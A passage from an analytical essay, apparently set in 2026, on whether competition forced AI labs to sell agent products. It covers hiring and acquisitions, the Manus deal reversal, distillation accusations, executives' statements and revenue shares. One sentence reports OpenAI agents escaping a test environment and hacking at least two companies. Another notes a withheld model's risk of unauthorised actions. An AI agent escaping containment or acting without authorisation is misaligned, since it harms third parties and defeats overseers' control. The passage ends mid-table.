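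The same caution applies to all four moves. Hiring is good evidence that the later design wasn't independent. But a company usually hires people for a product it already wants to build, so hiring is poor evidence about where the decision to sell agents came from.

Steinberger's own account has little to do with rivals. He has said that he wanted a personal assistant of this kind, expected the big labs to make one, and built it himself when they hadn't. When he joined OpenAI, he explained that he would rather change the world than build a large company, and that OpenAI offered the fastest way to reach everybody. (People do tend to describe their career moves in flattering terms.)

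OpenClaw ran on Pi, so influence passed from Claude Code to Pi, then to OpenClaw, and then to an employee of OpenAI. Anthropic's design could affect OpenAI this way without anyone there copying Anthropic.

Meta's purchase of Manus left a longer public record because the Chinese government intervened. Manus's maker, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), it became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta completed the purchase that December. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) gives the price as around $2 billion and says official attention began on January 8, when China's commerce ministry announced that several departments would examine the deal.

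In March, officials called Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing for meetings. They then stopped the two from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources cited by Quartz (2026). *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that on April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and required the parties to withdraw from the deal.

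By then, Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, as the law firm O'Melveny noted in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Quartz reported that former Manus employees were still working at Meta's Singapore site while Manus's founders remained in China.

The original investors then bought the company back. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) named Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund among them. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported the buyback in August. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was running independently under its founders by early September.

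China's government could reverse Meta's ownership of Manus, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned from their Manus colleagues. Muse came out at about the time Manus regained its independence. Even if Muse contains nothing from Manus, the two can't be treated as unconnected.

The government objected to foreign ownership on national security grounds, and it let Manus go on selling agents. The case shows that a state can undo a large deal in this industry after it has closed. No one has tested whether a state could also take the products off the market.

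### How separate the Chinese labs are

Chinese labs are still the best candidates for independent cases. They are short of chips, answer to a different government, and get some of their money from different investors. DeepSeek is the clearest example. The hedge fund High-Flyer created it and paid for its early work, so it did not need to impress Silicon Valley investors with a plan for agents.

DeepSeek was also slow. It presented its V3.1 model in August 2025 as a first step towards agents, and the version of DSH that Dai read a year later was still numbered 0.1.1. Claude Code was 18 months old by then. If investors were hurrying the other labs, a lab they couldn't hurry should be late, so DeepSeek's delay fits the investor narrative rather well. The delay equally fits a research lab that was short of chips and cared more about models than products.

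Other Chinese companies have closer ties to American investors. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment firm, led a $75 million funding round for Manus in May 2025, according to Blockport's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2B Manus Deal*. HSG used to be the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, another Silicon Valley firm.

The Chinese labs also have ties to one another. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, while selling agents of their own. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes the model's architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek's V3. If K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder came out within days of each other, that is some evidence about when agent models became possible in China, but it is weaker than it would be if the two labs had no ties.

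Ji, a founder of Manus, explained the product's design in a July 2025 essay. Ji had trained models from scratch at an earlier startup, but GPT-3 and similar models made them irrelevant overnight. For Manus, Ji's team chose to build a harness around other companies' models so that the product would improve whenever those models did.

That is an independent business judgment, and it is evidence for a common technical cause, because the plan works only if general models are good enough to act.

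### Models trained on a rival's answers

A lab that can't buy enough chips can save some of the work through distillation. To distil an agent, the lab sends a stronger model thousands of tasks, records the steps the model takes and the tools it calls, and trains its own model to do the same. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the attempts of the lab's model, and use those tasks or grades in reinforcement learning.

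Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accuses three Chinese labs of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer-use agents and computer vision |
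| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic says that it released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That would be far shorter than any gap between launches, and it fits imitating a rival's roadmap much better than parallel work. The case against DeepSeek is weaker, because DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges and most of the specific aims Anthropic lists for it have little to do with tools.

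The accusations grew during the year. In a letter of June 10, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to a news report on Euronext. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

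Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, dates those 151 million to between May and July and lists agentic abilities, tool use and coding among the targets. (The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba figures shouldn't be added together.)

According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic also alleged that some Chinese labs had sent their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own.

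Even if every accusation is true, these reports can't show that the models of July 2025 were copies. The Alibaba campaigns took place in 2026, long after Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025. In its February post, Anthropic didn't date the start of the other campaigns, and it didn't accuse Zhipu, which also released GLM-4.5 in July 2025. Labs may have distilled American models earlier without anyone catching them.

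Distillation also explains how quickly a lab built an agent better than it explains why the lab chose to build one. A lab that collects examples of Claude operating a computer has presumably already decided to build an agent that can do the same.

A second source of evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. According to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026), the company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts, whom Fried doesn't name, believe much of this use was distillation.

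They may be right, but the filing doesn't identify the customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) adds that the estimate could change as Anthropic gets better at spotting violations. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so an ordinary programmer there who buys access from a reseller may well be breaking the terms too. The February post describes resellers that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

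The percentage is also a share of Anthropic's sales, not of the training data behind any rival's model. It doesn't show how much a rival learned, because a few well-chosen examples could help a lab more than a large, expensive set.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to the report about the June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

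Governments joined the argument in July, when Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Its commerce ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported.

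Independent researchers also doubted the claim about Moonshot's new model. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several saw no evidence for it and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. But a lab can invent new techniques and also train on a rival's answers, so the innovations don't rule that out.

Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't inspect the account records it relies on. But *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations in February, and Anthropic says that other companies saw the same activity in some cases. Some Chinese labs probably distilled American models on a large scale, but how much this improved their agents is unknown.

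### How many independent cases remain

The number of independent cases depends on what is being counted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count as three cases of developing the ability to train a model that can act, because all three seem to have started before any of them had shown a product. The Chinese models of July 2025 can reasonably be treated as one more case, since their makers shared investors, designs and published recipes.

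These four cases aren't fully independent either. Under the formula for correlated measurements given earlier, they count as 2.5 independent cases if the correlation between them is 0.2, and as 1.6 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero because the labs shared papers, tests and staff. That leaves about two independent observations that agent models had become workable.

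Product designs provide even fewer independent observations. Most of the terminal and office agents were influenced by Claude Code, and the always-on assistants came after OpenClaw showed that people wanted one. Each type of product therefore counts as little more than one observation, however many companies sell it.

The argument for inevitability depends most on the decision to sell agents at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each planning agents that operate a screen before any of them launched one. But the press had already reported OpenAI's plans, so Anthropic and Google may have been responding to a launch they expected. The three companies therefore made between one and three independent decisions, and all three were American and competed for many of the same customers. The other companies, including all the Chinese ones, launched their agents after a rival's was already on sale.

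## What company documents and executives say

Lab leaders' own statements are the most direct evidence of why labs sell agents. But executives speak to staff, investors and lawmakers for different reasons, and most of their statements became public because someone leaked them or the company wanted them read. A statement is most informative if the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different.

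### Two calls to catch up with Anthropic

In March 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo said, calling Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". OpenAI's recent projects had included the video app Sora, the web browser Atlas and a hardware device. The Wall Street Journal obtained the remarks, and The Decoder summarised its report in *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*.

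Simo had a reason to dramatise the threat, since people may accept cuts to their projects more easily if they think a rival is winning. But she didn't invent it. According to the Journal, the immediate trigger was Anthropic's rise among businesses, which owed much to Claude Code and Cowork.

By then OpenAI had been selling agents for more than a year, so the speech can't explain why it started. Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers* reports that Codex had passed two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January. The speech helps explain why OpenAI then put more effort into agents and which kinds it chose. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's browser-based agent mode had lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for. Simo wanted more of the kinds of agent that were selling well for Anthropic.

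Competition didn't always push OpenAI towards agents. Three months earlier, in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" when Google's latest Gemini model topped the leaderboards, and put other projects aside to improve ChatGPT itself, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*.

In April 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin warned the company's AI engineers and researchers in a memo that Google had to close "the gap in agentic execution" to win "the final sprint". The memo leaked to The Information, and TechRadar quoted it in *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’*. Google had formed a "strike team" to compete with Claude Code, and Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu were both directly involved.

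In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai reported for Reuters that at a town hall that month, as Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model, Brin also urged hundreds of employees to move faster. Cai relied on anonymous sources, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement.

Brin no longer has an executive title, but one of Cai's sources said that he used a co-founder's implicit power to steer resources toward AI that can improve itself. An alarming gap is a useful argument for doing that. Brin had also raised the alarm in an earlier memo, reported by 9to5Google in February 2025, which told the Gemini team that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level abilities across the board). Since he announced a final race one year and a final sprint the next, he would probably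 have written an urgent memo in most circumstances, so the urgency in itself isn't very informative.

The April memo is also mainly about improving Gemini for Google's own engineers, rather than about a product. The strike team's priority was to make Gemini better at working with Google's own code, and Google couldn't release a model trained on that code. The eventual aim was to automate AI research. This is the internal deployment that Stix and colleagues described. A law against selling coding agents would have left most of Brin's motive intact.

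Simo and Brin both reasoned that their companies had to improve at agents because Anthropic was succeeding with them. This is competitive necessity if they feared losing customers or the lead, and roadmap imitation if they were drawn to Anthropic's example. The two are hard to separate here because Anthropic was winning the customers and also had the design to copy.

Different events could have distinguished fear of losing customers from imitation. If Anthropic had won the same business customers with a cheaper chatbot, a lab worried about losing customers would have cut its own prices, while an imitator would have had no agent to copy. If Claude Code had succeeded only with customers whom OpenAI could never serve, OpenAI could have ignored it without losing anyone, but might still have copied it.

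Anthropic's sales also showed that people would pay for agents, which would have given OpenAI a reason to invest more even if it was in no danger of losing anybody. The phrase "wake-up call" fits that explanation too.

### Plans from before Claude Code

OpenAI planned to build agents before any rival had succeeded with them, which counts against the idea that it was imitating a rival. The plan appears in OpenAI's ChatGPT strategy paper for the first half of 2025, which was written in late 2024 and became public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that could help with anything a smart person with a computer could do. It explained the timing by saying that its reasoning models had finally become good enough to carry out agentic tasks reliably.

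This paper is better evidence than most of what executives said in 2026, because OpenAI wrote it before Claude Code existed, to guide its own work and with no obvious intention of publishing it. It supports the explanation that the launches had a common technical cause, and it makes it very hard to argue that OpenAI got the idea of agents from Claude Code's success.

The paper doesn't rule out every kind of imitation. Anthropic had shown computer use in October 2024, so OpenAI's planners could have had a rival's demonstration in mind, though not a rival's sales. The paper also considers which competitors could threaten ChatGPT, and a lab can decide that a technology is ready while worrying about its rivals.

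OpenAI's interest in agents was older still. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform on which AI systems learned to use games and websites by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Tech Brew points out that OpenAI's first commercial product, in 2020, was for developers and businesses, and that it launched a coding tool called Codex in 2021. That version of Codex wasn't an agent, because it turned a written request into code and left the rest to the programmer. ChatGPT's unexpected success then drew OpenAI towards consumers, so Simo's new direction was partly a return to the company's earlier work.

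Google had earlier plans too. In the February 2025 memo, Brin told the Gemini team to become the world's most efficient coders and AI scientists by using Google's own AI. Anthropic released Claude Code that same week, so Claude Code's success can't have prompted the idea. Despite its ambition and the competition in early 2025, Google was clearly behind by April 2026. Two of Cai's sources blamed limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's leaders, which had left coding short of resources.

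### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October 2026 S-1 had to describe the risks to its business, and leaving out an important one could have exposed the company to lawsuits. Companies filing an S-1 therefore tend to list nearly every risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of threats in a filing of roughly 300. A warning that competition could hurt the company is routine in these filings and would appear whether or not the competition left Anthropic any choice.

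Anthropic's S-1 filing discusses "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this the company's core business plan. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this.

That is a claim of competitive necessity, and agents are central to it because a model that improves AI has to write code and run experiments. Nolan quotes Anthropic as writing that its models already produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. But needing agents for its own work doesn't mean Anthropic had to sell one to office workers, though sales could help pay for the research.

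The claim also helps to sell shares, since investors hoping for enormous growth may prefer a company that plans to automate AI research to one that sells useful office software. Anthropic did attach serious warnings to the plan. It wrote that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, could undermine the work its models do internally, and that it might become less able to measure the problem. A company that saw this danger and went ahead might feel trapped, or it might think it could manage the risk.

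Shareholders would find it difficult to force Anthropic to release an agent. On the filing's cover pages, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A company that the co-founders control will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors. Public shareholders therefore couldn't simply vote out the founders for withholding an agent. Pressure to release one would have to come from customers, employees or the need to raise more money.

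Anthropic also justifies its own existence with an inevitability argument. In Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic calls its work a calculated bet and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave the field to others (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

Anthropic's founders had no customers to lose by staying out. They chose to enter because they believed the rest of the industry would go ahead anyway. As in the stag hunt, such a belief can be partly self-fulfilling if each lab enters only because it expects the others to.

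### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

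People at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the petition as employees, which makes it look less like corporate public relations. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it may partly be a message that OpenAI wanted lawmakers to hear.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on September 6, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. He argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

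Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry in November, with perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Two more proposals came out on November 30. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the second part of an essay from September. He also revealed a delay in training in it, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,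 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier.

These proposals all concern how capable models become and how quickly, and have much less to do with agent products. A limit on perplexity, for example, would leave Codex, Cowork and dots on sale, because they run on models that already exist. So even a sincere statement that competition prevents a lab from slowing its research doesn't establish that competition forced it to sell agents, since the lab could feel trapped in the race to superintelligence and still be happy to sell them.

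The fears behind the proposals do involve agents. Amodei's September essay described large numbers of them spreading across the internet faster than people could control them, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. But a lab can fear what future agents might do and still want to keep selling its current ones.

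### A trap or an excuse

There are good reasons to believe that many of the people calling for a slowdown mean it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is a strange thing to say for commercial advantage. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also at times slowed down voluntarily.

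Anthropic's delay is the clearest case. In an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

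At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, a lab that stopped completely for six weeks would end up with models that could handle tasks roughly 77% as long as those they could otherwise have handled. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, so its loss should be smaller, a real disadvantage but one that a lab can survive.

One reason to suspect that competition is an excuse is that a lab that says it can't slow down alone can keep going and still get credit for wanting to stop. Coxon didn't accept that competition excused the labs, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who worked at the same company as Coxon, agreed about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best, so their disagreement was about how much choice the company had.

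Lobbying is a better test than sincerity of whether competition traps the labs, because a trapped lab should welcome rules that bind every lab. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Anthropic's record is mixed. Lansing notes that it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker bill.

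This evidence favours the excuse explanation, though a lab could want to slow down and still object to a particular bill. A state's audit rules might be badly written, for instance, and they wouldn't bind a lab in China.

Leaders' statements also suggest what they would do without rivals. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it undesirable implies that Anthropic would carry on even if it could stop, rather than continuing only because it has no choice. Amodei's reasons included the great benefits of AI, a belief that Anthropic could build it safely, and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first.

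Altman and Brockman want limits on the AI race, but they show even less sign of feeling trapped in it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They say competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

The labs' conduct in September 2026 can support either side. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on September 12. A week later, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra's momentum. 凤凰网's summary adds that Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety and declined to comment. A lab that competition kept from slowing down would behave this way, but so would one that never intended to slow down.

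OpenAI's conduct that month is more informative. It held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about the model's behaviour. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions. Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI presented dots, its rival to Meta's Muse.

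OpenAI held back the better model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. If competition had left it no choice, it would presumably have released that model, particularly since persistence is useful in an agent that works around the clock. So the claim that no lab can slow down alone is too strong if it means that no lab can delay anything.

The delay disrupted OpenAI's plans fairly little, though, because it could run dots on GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI also limited dots to read-only tools for unsolicited research and required the user's approval for purchases. It evidently thought these measures made the older model safe enough. OpenAI accepted a weaker model, but it still launched an always-on agent while Muse was getting a lot of attention.

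We can't tell from this what OpenAI would have done if the safety concern had also applied to GPT-6 Astra. It would then have had to choose between launching a product it was worried about and leaving the market to Meta for a while, which would have been a much better test of whether competition made launching necessary.

A delay can also have a commercial motive. By August, Google had postponed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because internal tests showed that it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to Cai's sources. Competition delayed this launch, since releasing a disappointing model might have been worse than releasing nothing. A delay shows that a lab was able to wait, but not necessarily that it was being cautious.

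The labs have shown that they can delay a launch by several weeks, and sometimes forgo a better model, without waiting for other labs to do the same. It is still unknown whether they could delay by a year or forgo a whole type of product. An executive who says the company couldn't may be sincere but wrong.

### What an offer to slow together implies

A lab in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely offer to hold back if its rivals do, but a lab for which agents are simply good business has no reason to make that offer unless it expects its rivals to refuse.

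A lab's sincere offer to slow down if others do is relevant to whether the industry had to race. If every lab that matters would prefer to slow down together, they are racing because they have no agreement with inspections and penalties, and governments could change that.

The offer to slow down if other labs do is not evidence against the claim that a single firm must keep up, because it also implies that the lab may continue if they don't. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic takes roughly this position. He reads it as willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but as saying that most of the other measures must apply across the industry.

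But offering to slow down if all its rivals agree costs a lab little when it expects them to refuse. Suppose slowing down would cost the lab $10 billion, and it thinks there is a 2% chance that all its rivals will agree. The offer then has an expected cost of only $200 million. If appearing responsible is worth more than that to the lab, it will make the offer whether or not it wants to slow down.

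The labs had some reason to think the chance was low. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Faced with the same rivalry, Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, instead wants the United States to pause AI research first to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if that fails. A pause would show seriousness far better than another conditional offer, because the United States would be making a sacrifice before anyone else had agreed to anything.

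Even the most sincere of these offers don't help answer whether agents were inevitable, because they were proposals to limit how capable models become. None of the labs' leaders offered to withdraw agent products if their rivals did the same. They may think today's agents are safe enough, or they may simply want to keep selling them.

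## Revenue, customers and the firms that came late

If competition forced the labs to sell agents, labs that stayed out should have lost business. Many people believe they did, because Anthropic's sales rose sharply after it released Claude Code. Sales figures can show that an early firm did well, but the claim also requires that late firms did badly because they were late.

### What Anthropic earned

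Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public in mid-2025. The product's run-rate revenue was about $1 billion within six months and over $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The company's total run-rate revenue rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that it reached $47 billion in May.

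Actual revenue was lower. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) cites annual figures from the S-1 of $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. The 2025 figure is about half the run-rate Anthropic had reached by the end of that year. The May run-rate still looks sound, because Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion annualized. Revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

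Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, after price cuts and discounts took off about $600 million. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, worked out from news reports that sales had barely grown between July and September.

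OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, up from about $6.7 billion. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) warns that the two labs count differently. Anthropic includes everything its cloud partners sell, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels. (In April, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* described a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of overstating its run-rate by billions.)

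Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Subtracting half of its third-quarter revenue would put Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI. But that subtracts too much, because the partners keep only part of the price, so Anthropic was probably still ahead.

### Revenue from agents and revenue from better models

Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February 2026. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on what businesses spend on AI, puts sales of the labs' own coding agents at $24 billion by September, up from $1 billion a year earlier. That appears to be an annualised figure. Anthropic and OpenAI together had third-quarter revenue of $27 billion, or $108 billion a year, so coding agents brought in a similar share, roughly a fifth.

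The rest of the revenue doesn't all come from chatbots. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, which brought in $13.1 billion in the first half, compared with $3.2 billion from subscriptions, according to GeekPark's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). Some metered customers use Claude to summarise documents and some have built agents on it that compete with Claude Code, but the published totals don't separate these uses.

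Menlo reports that agents now account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which labs measure and bill for use. If Anthropic's metered customers are similar to OpenRouter's, most of them are paying for agent work of some kind. But OpenRouter's users are developers, who probably run more agents than most businesses do.

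Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and it overtook human traffic in early February, after Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Claude Code and Codex had both been on sale for months by then, but customers bought far more agent work when the models improved. One would expect this if the labs launched agents at about the same time mainly because of a common technical cause.

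It also means a lab could earn a good deal from agents without selling any, by selling its model and letting other companies write the harness, as Anthropic does for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $10 billion on coding products from companies other than the labs, and those companies pay the labs for models. A lab with no coding agent would have given up its part of the $24 billion, but it would have recovered some of that in fees from the companies that sold agents instead.

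So the figures make a better case that a lab needed a model good at agent work than that it needed an agent product.

Menlo also found that 55% of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets, and the rest from existing budgets for software or staff. A lab that stayed out would therefore have missed a large new market rather than lost existing customers. The earlier table of predictions lists missed sales under a common technical cause and lost customers under competitive necessity.

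### Who has the business customers

Menlo also estimates how businesses divide their spending on direct access to models.

| Lab | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, and its website congratulated Anthropic on going public. Menlo gains if people believe that Anthropic is winning. The estimates could still be right, but outsiders can't check most of the underlying data.

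PitchBook (2026), which sells financial data, credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding. This may not be an independent estimate, because Menlo published the same percentage in December 2025 for Anthropic's share of coding.

Even if Menlo is right that Google's share fell, Google's sales may have grown. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI grew to 5.4 times its previous level in the year. If spending on direct access to models grew as fast, Google's revenue from it more than doubled, since 5.4 × 9/21 is about 2.3. So Google may not have lost many customers.

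Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software and isn't an investor in any of the labs, tracks the share of its American customers that pay each lab. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in spring 2026 and led by 41% to 39% in May, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

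These percentages count the businesses that paid each lab, so they aren't market shares in the usual sense. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that any payment during the month counts, so a firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. A firm can also count for both labs. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI in October, but the two labs' percentages add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses, about half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both.

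If half the customers buy from both labs, a lab that loses a customer to a rival's agent often loses only part of that customer's spending. The customer still has an account and can shift its work back next month. Begeek also found that businesses switch models easily, depending on performance, price and rules about data.

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee each month, compared with $16.32 at the typical firm. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

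Anthropic also depends on a few buyers. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A lab that wanted those engineering teams as customers had good reason to worry about not having a coding agent. The same pressure is much harder to find on a lab that sold mainly to consumers.

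Anthropic, for example, led in agents for more than a year, but most ChatGPT consumers stayed with it. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, as saying that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

### Early, late and absent firms compared

Almost no large AI company stayed out of agents entirely, so the comparison has to rely on firms that were late, or late with a particular kind of agent. Meta is the clearest case among the companies that train their own models, because it released Muse so late. Apple came closest to staying out. In June 2024 it promised a version of Siri that could act inside apps, and it hadn't delivered it by the end of 2025.

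| Timing | Firm | What happened to it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
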